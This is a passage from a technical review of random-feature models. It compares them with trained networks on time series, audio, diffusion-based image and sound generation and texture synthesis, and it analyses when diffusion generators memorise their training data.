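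Even for this easy target, accuracy depends on the standard deviation of the random weights. In eight dimensions, Liao got an error of 0.0004 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but 0.036 with a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 10, which had worked well on the square, the error was 0.21. Predicting the same constant everywhere would have given an error of about 0.04.

### Speech and audio

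In 2014, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues reported that kernel methods, scaled up with random features, matched deep networks at speech recognition on TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 English sentences read aloud. A few years later, Jordi Pons and Xavier Serra passed music and street sounds through convolutional networks with random weights and trained only a simple classifier on the outputs. Some of these networks did better than standard hand-designed audio features, but not as well as the best trained networks.

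TIMIT contains about five hours of speech, whereas OpenAI's Whisper, a fully trained network released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours. A match on TIMIT is therefore weak evidence about how random features would compare with current systems.

On some smaller audio tasks, random filters come close to trained networks or beat them. In tests by Saadatmand and colleagues, Hydra, which uses random filters, misclassified 2.7% of recordings of single spoken digits from speakers it hadn't heard in training, compared with 1.8% for MS4N and 1.4% for ConvTran, both trained networks. Hydra had the lowest error of all the methods, 17.8%, at identifying insects by their wingbeats. But it misclassified 41% of whale calls, compared with 23% for MS4N. On a mosquito species task with 280,000 recordings, Hydra's error was 13.1% and MS4N's was 6.5%.

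### What the favourable tasks share

In both fields, people know a good deal about which features will be useful before they see any data. Many time series differ in short shapes that can occur anywhere and at any speed, and ROCKET's sliding filters, dilations and shares of positive results suit such shapes. For a differential equation, a modeler who knows roughly how fast the solution varies can choose which frequencies to draw. Training the hidden layer would largely produce features that the design already provides. Where the assumptions behind the design are wrong, as with Hydra on pedestrian counts or large weights in eight dimensions, fixed features can do worse than very simple methods.

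Random features do well on time series and differential equations for different reasons. A typical time series archive has a few hundred labelled examples, too few for a network to learn filters much better than random ones. Göring and colleagues saw a similar pattern with small samples of CIFAR-10. A differential equation provides as many exact equations as needed, so the difficulty is solving them to many digits, which least squares usually does better than gradient descent.

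For a few hundred labelled series, ROCKET is a sensible first choice, because it takes minutes and a trained network will probably not do much better. With a million series, a trained network is more likely to be worth days of computation, but running Hydra first would take less than an hour and would show how much room there is for improvement.

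## Can random features generate images and audio?

Random features have produced rough pictures of clothing and short fragments of instrumental sound, but these are much worse than the output of trained generators. Random features do much better at the narrower task of generating more of a given texture, such as brickwork or applause. For many textures, a single layer of random filters works as well as a deep trained network.

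Generating an image is harder than classifying one because all the pixels have to fit together. A diffusion model breaks the task into many regression problems, and random feature models do regression well.

### How a diffusion model generates an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, first degrade real images in 1,000 small steps. Step k shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

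x_k = √(1 − β_k) x_{k−1} + √β_k · noise,

where β_k rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so one can jump from the original image x₀ to any step directly:

x_k = √ᾱ_k x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) ε, with ᾱ_k = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_k).

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise. After 1,000 steps, √ᾱ_k is about 0.006, so practically nothing of the image is left.

For each training example, the computer picks an image, a step and some noise at random, and combines them using this formula. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts ε. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

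To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and goes through the steps backwards. With ε̂ as the network's prediction and z as fresh Gaussian noise, each step computes

x_{k−1} = (x_k − β_k ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱ_k)) / √(1 − β_k) + √β_k z.

This removes a little of the predicted noise, rescales the image and adds a smaller amount of new noise.

Predicting the noise ε amounts to estimating the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, because the best prediction of ε is the score multiplied by −√(1 − ᾱ_k). The score points toward more probable noisy images.

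Suppose the data are single numbers, either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and ᾱ_k = 0.8. The two values shrink to −0.89 and 0.89, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the noisy value is 0.5, the original was 1 with 99% probability, so the noise almost certainly pushed the value down. The best prediction of ε is −0.84. The score is 1.87, which is positive because slightly larger values are more probable.

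The best prediction here is a nonlinear function of the noisy value. If a model could learn only linear functions, every sampling step would be a linear operation plus Gaussian noise. The generated numbers would then follow a bell curve around 0 instead of clustering at −1 and 1.

This could be a problem for random features, which learn only the linear part of a target when the inputs are isotropic and N and n are proportional to d. Images aren't isotropic, but the noise is, so adding more of it brings them closer to this case. Ghorbani and colleagues found that high-frequency noise hurt random features much more than a trained network. At the highest noise levels a linear prediction is nearly right, so the problem is probably at intermediate levels.

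### Good regression is enough

Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, proved that a diffusion model generates nearly the right distribution if it estimates the score accurately. They measure the error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Up to a constant factor, the total variation between the generated and the real distribution is at most

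√KL · e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + Lmh)√T + ε_score √T.

Each term covers one source of error:

- The first arises because sampling starts from pure noise, although the degraded images still contain a trace of the originals. T measures how long the noising lasts, e^(−T) is the fraction of the original pixel values that remains, and KL measures how far the data are from pure noise.
- The second comes from taking steps of finite size h. L limits how fast the score can change, and m is the root-mean-square size of the data.
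- The third comes from errors in the score. The root-mean-square error must be at most ε_score at every timestep.

The theorem doesn't cover how to learn the score. Chen and colleagues say precise guarantees for learning it are difficult because they would require understanding the non-convex training of neural networks. Random features look attractive because theorems already bound their regression error.

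### A random feature model with gates

Saha and Tran (2023), in *Generalization Bound for Diffusion Models using Random Features*, combined the two ideas in the diffusion random feature model, which is also part of Saha's thesis. At timestep k, it predicts the noise in pixel j as

Σᵢ aᵢⱼ cos(gₖᵢ) sin(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The sine features are drawn without using the data and then frozen. Training adjusts the output weights aᵢⱼ and the numbers gₖᵢ. The cosine of gₖᵢ acts as a gate that can weaken feature i at timestep k, switch it off or reverse its sign.

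At any one timestep the gates are constants, so multiplying them into the output weights gives an ordinary random feature model with N features and d outputs. Saha and Tran prove that, at a single timestep and under the same limit on the output weights, the model can represent the same functions with or without the gates.

The timesteps aren't independent, however, because they share the output weights. Suppose removing noise requires a feature to affect only the first pixel at timestep 10 and only the second pixel at timestep 90. No gate can do this, because a gate multiplies the feature's effect on all pixels by the same number.

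Sharing output weights across timesteps saves a lot of memory. With 784 pixels, 80,000 features and 100 timesteps, separate random feature models would have 6.3 billion output weights. The gated model has 62.7 million output weights and 8 million gates, or about 71 million trained parameters in total. Saha and Tran criticise existing diffusion models for having millions of parameters, but their model is also large.

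The gates also make the fitting problem nonconvex. Suppose the best coefficient for some feature is 1. Both g = 0 with output weight 1 and g = π with output weight −1 give this coefficient. Halfway between them, g is π/2 and the output weight is 0, so the coefficient is 0 and the error is larger. If the gates were frozen, fitting the output weights would again be ridge regression, even across all timesteps. Training both together has no closed-form solution, and the result can depend on the starting values.

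*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) keep the fit convex by treating each noise level separately. Both analyse random feature models whose output weights minimise a penalised squared error at one fixed noise level. This makes the theory much simpler, but a generator built this way needs a separate set of output weights for every noise level.

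### Tests on clothing and two sound clips

Saha and Tran trained their image model on 100 dresses from Fashion-MNIST, using 80,000 features, 100 timesteps and 30,000 epochs. They compared its results by eye with those of a fully connected network of the same form that also trains wᵢ and bᵢ, and with those of plain random features, where only the output weights change.

The gated model generated fifteen pictures from noise, and they began to resemble dresses. Most of the fully connected network's pictures were the same image with a dark shadow. Plain random features produced very noisy pictures that were barely recognisable.

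The models did better when they only had to remove noise from an existing picture. Saha and Tran added 20% noise to fifteen dresses that weren't in the training set. The gated model recovered pictures very similar to the originals in shape and size. The fully connected network did well on most but failed on a few, while plain random features left visible noise. In a second run, on 100 pictures of shoes, the gated model again removed noise well but produced only the basic features of a shoe when it started from noise.

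Part of the weakness in generation may come from the noise schedule. Saha and Tran kept Ho and colleagues' range for β but used 100 steps instead of 1,000. By the formula above, √ᾱ_k is still 0.60 at the last step, so the model never trains on pure noise, yet sampling starts from it. The generated pictures seemed to improve with 1,000 steps. Saha and Tran attribute this to the larger number of steps, but the training images also contained far more noise by the last step. Their printed sampling formula also swaps β_k and √β_k relative to their derivation, which may be just a misprint.

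The audio experiment used one guitar clip and one flute clip for training, each with 5,560 points. Each clip would last about 0.7 seconds at 8,000 points per second, the sampling rate of an ordinary telephone line. With 15,000 features, the gated model generated signals similar to the two training clips, while the fully connected network generated only noise. The gated model also cleaned up a noisy recording of both instruments playing together, though it added some extra sounds.

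If each clip is one input, the sound model has about 85 million trained parameters, while the two clips together contain 11,120 points. An output similar to a training clip is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to make new sounds, because it may have memorised the clip. George, Veiga and Macris (2026) study when random feature generators memorise their data in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*.

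The comparison with the fully connected network also favours frozen features less than it seems to. To keep the number of trained weights equal, the fully connected network would have about 42,000 hidden units for images, instead of 80,000, and about 7,600 for sound clips. It could leave its hidden weights at their random starting values and work as a gated random feature model with that many features. If it produces only noise, either these sizes are too small or, more likely, the training went wrong. Different step sizes or starting weights might have fixed the training.

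In their abstract, Saha and Tran call the results comparable to those of the fully connected network, but in their conclusion they call them better. Without a measure of quality, it is hard to tell which description is right.

The tests also lack a convolutional network, the standard choice for diffusion on images. A random convolutional model would have been a useful comparison too, because in image recognition, convolution and pooling improved random features far more than training did. The clearest result, the gain over plain random features, suggests that a model with frozen features benefits from adapting their strength to the noise level.

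### What trained generators achieve

Researchers usually score image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the means and covariances of features that a trained recognition network extracts from generated and real images. Lower is better, and 0 means these statistics are identical.

In 2020, Ho and colleagues reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, the best score at the time for generators that aren't told which class of object to produce. They used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. *PotentialEP* (2026) reports scores between 3.51 and 3.64 for four trained generators. The work explores how to train generators without backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, and doesn't aim for record scores. One network trained without backpropagation scored 3.64, compared with 3.54 for a network trained with it.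 Networks can therefore avoid backpropagation without freezing their hidden layers, and still generate good images.

Saha and Tran's fifteen pictures are far too few for a meaningful FID, so nobody can quantify the gap. But their model produced rough greyscale outlines of a single kind of object, while the CIFAR-10 generators produce colour images of ten kinds. Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, also list video, proteins, new materials and weather forecasts among the uses of trained diffusion models.

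### How much the error bound guarantees

The error bound behind Saha and Tran's claim of interpretability has the same first two terms as the one by Chen and colleagues. For the third, Saha and Tran insert an approximation error of the C/√N kind known from ordinary random features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score term is at most a constant times

C₂ √(TKd/N) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ))),

where K is the number of timesteps. For d = 784, K = 100, N = 80,000 and 95% confidence, this is about 3.4 · C₂ · √T. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if C₂√T is well below 0.3.

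That depends on C₂, which the theorem and the lemmas behind it define differently. The lemmas limit the output weights to C/N, so C is at least N times the largest weight, and N is 80,000 here. In the theorem, C₂ can be the largest weight itself. If the largest weight were 0.01, the score term would be 0.034√T by the theorem's definition, but at least 2,700√T by the lemmas'.

The proof supports the lemmas' definition. Since a sine is never larger than 1, a model with weights up to C/N can't predict a value above C. Noise in a pixel often reaches 2, so C should be at least 2. In Saha and Tran's 100-step schedule, T is about 0.5, which makes the score term at least 4.8. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 190 million features, even with C as low as 2. The first term isn't small either, because e^(−T) is 0.60, the fraction of each image that remains.

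The bound also gets worse as the number of timesteps K grows, although more timesteps seemed to improve the pictures. Saha and Tran's score term has a factor √K, which they don't explain and which the theorem by Chen and colleagues doesn't have. It may arise because the timesteps share output weights. Saha and Tran's lemma guarantees good weights for one timestep, but their theorem requires one set of weights that works for all of them. One could construct such a set by giving each timestep its own N/K features and using the gates to switch off the rest. Replacing N with N/K in the approximation error gives exactly the factor √K, though the constant must be slightly larger for the guarantee to hold for all timesteps at once. In the image model, each timestep would then have only 800 features.

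Even a repaired theorem would need another error term. The lemma covers targets that are averages of sine features with coefficients limited by C, so these targets never exceed C, but the best noise prediction can be arbitrarily large. If a pixel in an almost completely noisy image has the value 50, nearly all of it must be noise, so the right prediction is about 50. The resulting error may be tiny, because such values practically never occur.

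Total variation is also a problem for images. Chen and colleagues point out that it equals 1 whenever the real data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, because the sampler spreads its outputs over the whole space. Pictures on a black background probably lie on such a surface, since some corner pixels are always black. Chen and colleagues therefore stop the sampling slightly early and show that the output is close in total variation to slightly noisy data, which are a short distance from the real data. Saha and Tran's theorem doesn't include this step, and its condition on the score excludes data on a lower-dimensional surface.

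The bound's most serious omission is the size of the training set. The third term measures how well some choice of weights could approximate the score if the true distribution were known. It doesn't show that training on 100 dresses finds these weights, and the bound would be the same for a model trained on a single dress. Rahimi and Recht's learning bound for ordinary random features accounts for the size of the training set with a term of order 1/√n. Saha and Tran's theorem has no such term, so it bears on how many features a generator needs but not on how many training images.

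### Textures from random filters

Random features have worked better for textures, which are patterns, such as pebbles or a brick wall, that look much the same across the whole image. The task is to produce a new image with the same texture as a single example.

The best method in 2015, by Leon Gatys and colleagues, used VGG, a deep convolutional network trained to recognise objects. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, replaced it with a single convolutional layer of ReLU filters, drawn at random without using any images. The procedure is:

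1. Slide each filter over the example image and record its response at every position.
2. For every pair of filters, multiply their responses at each position and average the products over the image. The table of these averages is called a Gram matrix.
3. Start from an image of pure noise and compute its Gram matrix in the same way.
4. Adjust the pixels by a gradient method until the two matrices nearly agree.

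The averages record which responses tend to occur together, but not where. If one filter responded to horizontal edges and another to vertical ones, their product would be large at corners. Random filters have no such simple meaning, but many of them together describe a texture in great detail.

In this method, the random features only measure similarity, and the optimisation changes the picture itself. The method isn't a random feature model in the full sense, because it has no output weights and learns nothing from a collection of images. Each new picture requires its own optimisation of up to 2,000 iterations.

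The best version of Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues' model used 1,024 filters of eight sizes, from 3 by 3 to 55 by 55 pixels. Its textures often looked about as good as those from VGG and sometimes better, especially for regular patterns such as brick walls and grids. In single-layer networks with filters of one size, random filters did at least as well as filters learned from natural images. The researchers also compared patches from ten textures and found that random filters distinguished the textures about as well as VGG did.

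Gatys and colleagues had earlier reported that random networks fail at this task. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues, who include Gatys, suspect that the optimiser had stopped too early, and they multiplied the loss by ten million to prevent this. Part of the random filters' advantage over VGG also seems to come from easier optimisation, since on grids, the pictures made with random filters matched VGG's statistics better than pictures optimised to match those statistics.

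The main weakness is a lack of variety. The Gram matrix of 1,024 filters has about 525,000 different entries, while a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has only 270,000 values, so the entries can determine the example almost completely. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues saw less variety than with VGG, and in some deeper random networks the procedure reproduced the example exactly.

In *Synthesizing Diverse, High-Quality Audio Textures*, Antognini, Hoffman and Weiss (2018) applied the method to sounds such as applause, streams and wind chimes. They converted each sound to a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, and used six random one-layer networks with 512 filters each. The filters cover 2 to 64 time frames, or roughly 8 to 256 milliseconds, so they can respond to both short and longer events. A network trained on about a million labelled audio clips produced no better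 textures.

A more objective measure is whether a trained sound classifier gives the original and synthetic sounds the same labels. The table shows the results for 168 sounds, where lower scores are better. It includes an earlier method by Josh McDermott and Eero Simoncelli, which matches hand-designed statistics, and a neural method by Dmitry Ulyanov and Vadim Lebedev. The first row gives the scores of the original sounds after conversion to a spectrogram and back, which already causes some loss.

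| Method | Rhythmic sounds | Pitched sounds | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, converted and restored | 9.7 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| Random filters, Gram matrices only | 9.9 | 16.8 | 7.3 |
| Random filters with added terms for rhythm and variety | 14.9 | 19.0 | 10.0 |
| McDermott and Simoncelli | 16.7 | 33.2 | 8.3 |
| Ulyanov and Lebedev | 13.4 | 26.8 | 10.0 |

The scores in the second row are close to the best possible, but copying the original would also give a very good score. Antognini and colleagues found that random filters tend to copy. When the researchers gave too little weight to variety, the method reproduced the original wind chimes shifted by about two seconds and the original speech shifted by about three.

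Matching Gram matrices alone also loses the rhythm. It reproduces the sound of tapping, for example, but not the precise beat, because averaging over time discards when the taps occur. Antognini and colleagues added a term that compares how each filter's responses repeat after delays of 0.2 to 2 seconds. With this term and the variety term, the rhythm error on rhythmic sounds fell from 29.0 to 4.7, but the classifier scores got worse.

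*Sound texture synthesis using convolutional neural networks* (2019) reports that untrained networks performed as well as trained ones, although trained networks might need fewer filters. *Sound texture synthesis using RI spectrograms* (2019) found similar quality when there were enough random filters of various shapes. The shapes have to match the events in the sound, so the design uses tall, thin filters for impacts, for example.

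The method did less well on a singing voice, which isn't a texture. A voice's harmonics spread over a wider range of frequencies than a small filter covers at once, so larger random filters might help. A melody or a picture of a dress poses a further problem. The order of the notes and the position of the sleeves matter, and averaging over the whole recording or image discards most of that information.

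## Does a random feature generator create new samples or copy its training data?

A random feature generator can create new samples or copy its training data, depending on how many features it has, how many examples it learns from and how long it trains. For any diffusion model, the function that minimises the usual training loss reproduces the training set, so the model generates something new only if it does not reach that minimum.

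### Why a perfect fit copies

The loss asks for the noise ε in a noisy image x = √ᾱ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) ε, where x₀ is a training image. If nothing restricts the function, the best prediction is

ε̂(x) = (x − √ᾱ x̄(x)) / √(1 − ᾱ).

Here x̄(x) is a weighted average of the training images, and the weight of image xᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − √ᾱ xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ))). In many dimensions, a single image gets nearly all the weight. Suppose the images have 784 independent pixels with variance 1, and ᾱ = 0.9. A noisy version of one training image then has a squared distance of about 78 from its own shrunken original and about 1,490 from any other, so the other images' weights are smaller by a factor of about e^7,000. The prediction therefore removes everything that separates x from the nearest training image, and sampling ends at that image. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues,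 2025) points out that the exact minimiser avoids this only if the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension.

At low noise, a model can get a much lower training loss by copying its training data than by making the correct prediction. For standard Gaussian data with a noise variance, 1 − ᾱ, of 0.02, the correct prediction of the noise is about 0.14x. Its squared error per pixel is 0.98, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The exact minimiser of the training loss has an error near zero on noisy training images, but about 99 on noisy versions of new ones. To fit the training images this closely, it has to rise 50 times as steeply around each one as the correct prediction does. A model with too few features can't represent all these steep slopes, and a model that stops training early hasn't learned them yet.

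### The crossover at N = n

George and colleagues calculated how many features a random feature model needs to approach the exact minimiser. They use Gaussian data and give each noise level its own random features and its own output weights, which they fit by ridge regression. N, n and d grow in fixed proportions, so the limiting errors can be calculated exactly using Gaussian equivalence. They define memorisation in terms of the fitted function, not the samples it generates. A model memorises if its learned score is close to the exact minimiser's score instead of the true score.

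Suppose first that the model sees each training example with unlimited different draws of noise. At low noise levels, a model with far fewer features than examples has a small error on new data, while a model with far more features has a small training error but a large error on new data. The error on new data rises quickly around the point where the number of features equals the number of examples (N = n).

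The noisy versions of one example share part of their nonlinear feature values. This shared part is unrelated to the values for other examples, so it identifies the example. A linear combination of N features can respond to n such identifiers independently only if N is at least n, which is one way to understand this threshold.

Increasing the number of noise draws per example, m, averages out the noise and improves predictions when the model has fewer features (N) than examples (n), but when it has more features than examples, it forces the model to fit the whole steep bump around each example. With m = 1, the model has to fit only one point per example, so the problem resembles ordinary regression, with the usual peak in the error at N = n. At low noise, the error on new data then stays at least a hundred times smaller than with unlimited draws. Ordinary training draws fresh noise on every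 pass through the data, so m grows with the number of passes.

George and colleagues also tested whether the sampler copies its training data. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance to the nearest training example was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With 50 noise draws per example, copying was common when N exceeded n and disappeared when n exceeded N. However, they started the sampler from slightly noisy training examples that kept 90% of their original values. The test therefore shows that the sampler stays near a training example once it is close to one, but not that it would ever get close when started from pure noise.

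### Overfitting without copying

Pure noise may give a different result. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) studied exact kernels with n proportional to d and found three stages of training. The table gives the errors for pixels with variance 1 and a noise variance of 0.02.

| Training time | Prediction for a new noisy image | Squared error on new images | Samples generated from pure noise |
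|---|---|---|---|
| About d | Uses the covariance of the data | Lowest | New, Gaussian |
| A higher power of d | Treats the whole image as noise | About 50 | New, Gaussian |
| Longer than any power of d | Removes all but the nearest training image | About 99 | Copies |

In the second stage, the training error falls to zero, but the model does not copy its training images. It has fitted a narrow bump around each one. A sampling path that starts from pure noise stays nearly perpendicular to every training image, with a correlation of order 1/√d, so it never enters a bump. The proof for whole sampling paths covers the first stage and the beginning of the second.

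The samples are new but very limited, because in this regime the generated distribution depends only on the mean and covariance of the data. A Gaussian with the covariance of dresses would give smooth blends of dresses, because it can't represent a choice between long sleeves and none. A linear noise predictor fails in the same way on data that are either −1 or 1. According to Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, a model can avoid this failure if it learns features, if its architecture has local filters, or if the data are truly low-dimensional.

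### A model with 80,000 features and 100 images

Saha and Tran's gated generator has 800 times as many features as training images. Even if the features were divided equally among its 100 timesteps, each timestep would have eight features per image. If each of the 30,000 epochs used one random timestep and fresh noise for every image, the model saw about 300 noisy versions of each image at each timestep. According to George and colleagues' theory, the exact minimum of the loss in this setting lies far inside the region where the model memorises its training data.

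Training probably didn't reach that minimum. The exact minimiser would turn a slightly noisy image of an unseen dress into the nearest training image, but this model recovered images very similar to the originals. The rough outlines it generated from pure noise don't look like exact copies either. Images of real dresses also aren't Gaussian, so the threshold may be different for them.

The audio model may well have copied its two training clips. An easy check for both pictures and sounds would be to measure the distance from each generated sample to its nearest training example.

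### Two training times

Stopping training early can prevent copying even when the model has enough features to copy its training data. *On the Generalization Properties of Diffusion Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives error bounds for random feature generators as a function of training time. With suitable early stopping, the error is polynomially small and avoids the curse of dimensionality. The bounds get worse as the peaks of the data distribution move further apart. These upper bounds support early stopping but don't identify when copying begins.

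Bonnaire and colleagues calculated that time for the same model and Gaussian data as George and colleagues, starting from zero output weights. The speed of learning depends on the eigenvalues of an N-by-N matrix, which holds the average products of features over the noisy training data. If N is much larger than n, and n is much larger than d, the eigenvalues form three groups:

- About d large ones, of order N/d, belong to patterns shared by the whole dataset.
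- About n smaller ones, of order N/n, belong to the individual examples.
- The remaining ones affect neither the training error nor the error on new data.

In suitable units, gradient descent learns a pattern with eigenvalue λ in a time of about (N/d)/λ. The shared patterns therefore take a constant time to learn, and the individual examples take a time of order n/d. Doubling the number of examples doubles the time before the model memorises them, but doesn't delay learning the shared patterns. Between these two times, training and test errors stay nearly equal. Stopping training in this window also gives a better model when there are more examples. In the simulations, the model's squared error relative to the true score fell roughly as 1/√n.

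If n exceeds N, the model can't memorise its data however long it trains, although some overfitting remains.

### The same two times in U-Nets

To test this on trained networks, Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train U-Nets with about 4 million weights. Each training set had between 128 and 32,768 face photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels. Image quality, measured by FID, peaked after about 100,000 steps regardless of training set size. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image. The table applies these two figures to training sets of different sizes.

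| Training images | Steps until the best image quality | Steps until copying begins |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 512 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

With 128 training faces, the model starts copying before its images are good, so there is no point at which stopping training would give good new faces. With about 330, copying starts just as the images become good. The last row may overstate copying, because with 32,768 faces the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps.

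Bonnaire and colleagues found that the onset of copying was still proportional to n when they used every training image at every step, so that each image came up equally often whatever the size of the dataset. This rules out the simpler explanation that the network memorises an image after seeing it a certain number of times, and that copying starts later in larger datasets because each image comes up less often.

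They also varied the width of the U-Net, which gave it between 1 million and 16 million weights. Doubling the width halved each of the two times, so their ratio depended on n but not on the size of the network. The random feature theory gives the same result when N is much larger than n.

In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) studied the model's neural tangent kernel on the noisy training data. They found that the memorising group of eigenvalues exists only when the same example appears with several draws of noise. The value of n then determines how much later the model learns this group.

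Urfin and colleagues then tested whether these patterns cause copying. In one experiment, they trained a U-Net on 256 CelebA faces with eight noise draws each. The share of copies rose from zero to 86% during training, and the gap between the two groups of eigenvalues remained even though the kernel changed. They then repeated the training with a penalty equal to the n-th largest eigenvalue, which suppresses the smaller ones. No copies appeared in 10,000 steps, whereas about 50% of samples were copies without the penalty, and the test loss was no worse. This is much stronger evidence than matching curves, although it comes from one small dataset. They also started the sampler from noise used in training, which probably makes copying more likely than fresh noise would.

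One of the theory's predictions did not hold on faces, where the first group contained about n eigenvalues instead of the roughly d expected for data like those in the theorem. Urfin and colleagues attribute the difference to the uneven variation and low intrinsic dimension of natural images.

George and colleagues' predictions about m and n also held for U-Nets on Fashion-MNIST and handwritten digits. Copying increased when they used fewer images relative to the number of weights and, in large networks, when they used more noise draws. But the theory has no rule for converting N to the size of a U-Net, so it can't be used to predict how many images a given network can memorise.

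### Low-dimensional data and rank limits

The Gaussian data in these calculations vary in every direction, but images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models* (George and Macris, 2026) extends the theory to data that lie on a D-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional space. If the surface is flat, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to D instead of d.

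Memorisation still sets in near N = n, but it does less harm when the data lie on a flat surface. The score must move noisy points back to the surface, and all training examples lie on it, so moving towards the nearest example is correct in directions off the surface and wrong only along it. If D is small, the error in the score can fall for a while as N grows beyond n.

The benefit of a small D began to fade when George and Macris bent the surface so that only 5% of the data's variance came from a nonlinear term. In the theory, the curved part affects a random feature model like noise spread over all d dimensions. The low-dimensional structure of real images is unlikely to be flat, so it isn't clear how much a random feature generator would gain from it.

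Limiting the rank r of the matrix of output weights may also protect against overfitting. George and Macris (2026), in *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, do this to imitate the narrow middle section of a U-Net. The random features can then change the prediction in at most r directions. A fixed linear term is already correct along the data's own D directions, so the features only have to supply the pull in the other d − D directions.

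A higher rank r always lowered the training error. In simulations with trained three-layer networks and more than D examples, the test error fell until r reached d − D, then levelled off or rose. If 200-dimensional data (d = 200) occupy 60 dimensions (D = 60), this happens at a rank of 140. With fewer than D examples, the training data miss some directions in which the full data distribution varies, and the model wrongly suppresses variation there, which limiting the rank doesn't fix. The random feature theory broadly reproduced these patterns, though with little data, raising the rank sometimes increased the test error well before r reached d − D. Both the theory and the simulations measure the error at a single noise level, so they test for overfitting but not for whether the model copies its training data.

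### Conditional models lose variety

Many generators start from a condition, such as a caption or a low-resolution picture to be sharpened. In *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, Kim and Lee extended the theory to this case, assuming that each training condition is paired with exactly one image. They split the error on new conditions into the error in predicting the average of all images that fit the condition and the error in capturing the differences among those images.

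Once N exceeds n, adding features improves the samples' average but reduces their variety below its true level. Kim and Lee call this "malign generalization". In the limit of infinitely many features, the average is as good as that of a ridge regression from conditions to images, but the variety is zero.

This happens because, for each training condition, the target in the loss is the same clean image regardless of the added noise. A wide model can fit that target using the condition alone. It then ignores the noisy input for new conditions too, although that input is the only source of variety.

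A more informative condition also leads to copying with fewer features, since it leaves less of the image to fit. Kim and Lee confirmed both effects by running the full sampler from noise with random feature models on 64-dimensional Gaussian data. Wide models produced copies when given training conditions, but no sample was a copy when the condition was new. The copies don't contradict the finding that sampling paths miss the training examples, because here the condition itself identifies one.

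U-Nets trained to sharpen CelebA faces to 32 by 32 pixels behaved similarly. Given an 8-by-8 version of a training face, the network returned the training image. For a new face, it returned four nearly identical faces that fitted the condition but weren't copies. When the condition had only 2 by 2 pixels, the samples varied in both cases. These networks trained on 32,768 faces for 200,000 steps, or about six steps per image, far below the 300 steps per image at which copying began without conditions. Differences in the training setup may account for part of this gap. Such a model could badly mislead a user who takes several samples to see how uncertain a reconstruction is, because the samples agree even where the condition doesn't determine the answer.

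### What the theory leaves out

Most of these calculations treat one low noise level at a time, with a separate model for each. A real generator uses one network for all levels, and the most important level may not be a low one. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) compared networks on CIFAR-10 across the whole range and found that they were most prone to memorisation at intermediate noise. One network reproduced its training images even though its predictions for test images at low noise differed from those of the exact minimiser. Closeness to the exact minimiser at one low noise level is therefore an imperfect measure of copying.

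The theory also mostly leaves out the locality of convolutional networks. George and Macris cite work by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, who showed that locality, together with treating all positions alike, lets a model create new images by combining patches from different training images, even when it fits those patches closely. The random features in these theories connect to all pixels at once, so they can't create new images this way.

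Random feature generators also lack learned features, but locality may matter more for getting beyond Gaussian samples. The exact tangent kernel of a convolutional network has fixed features. Urfin and colleagues used it to generate faces, keeping only the r strongest patterns in the training data. With 3,072 training faces and a moderate r, it produced recognisable new faces that differed from the training images in hairstyle, accessories and apparent gender. As r grew well beyond n, the outputs became copies of training images. Fixed local features can thus generate new faces, though a few thousand random filters would probably do worse than this exact kernel, as they did in image classification.

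## Does training a small part of the hidden layer close the gap?

Training a small part of the hidden layer often closes the gap on small problems. Several methods keep much of the randomness of a random feature model but adapt part of the hidden layer to the training answers. Some of them match or beat fully trained networks on smooth test functions and tables of a few thousand examples. There is less evidence for large datasets, and it mostly favours full training.

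The lower bounds for random features suggest why training just a few features can matter so much. The bounds apply only to features chosen before the target is known, so they no longer hold once even a few features depend on the target. Training those features usually means losing some of the simplicity of ridge regression. For instance, Saha and Tran's trained time gates improved their pictures but made the fit non-convex. The table shows what each method adapts and how much of the exact fitting it keeps.

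| What adapts | Method | What least squares still solves exactly | What may fall short of the best solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some hidden units | Partially trained network | Output weights, for given hidden units | The trained units |
| Half of every unit | Semi-random features | Everything, with one hidden layer and one output | Earlier layers of deeper networks |
| Distribution of the hidden weights | Generative feature training | Output weights, for each draw | The distribution |
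| Choice among random units | Residual-guided selection | Output weights, at every stage | The set of chosen units |
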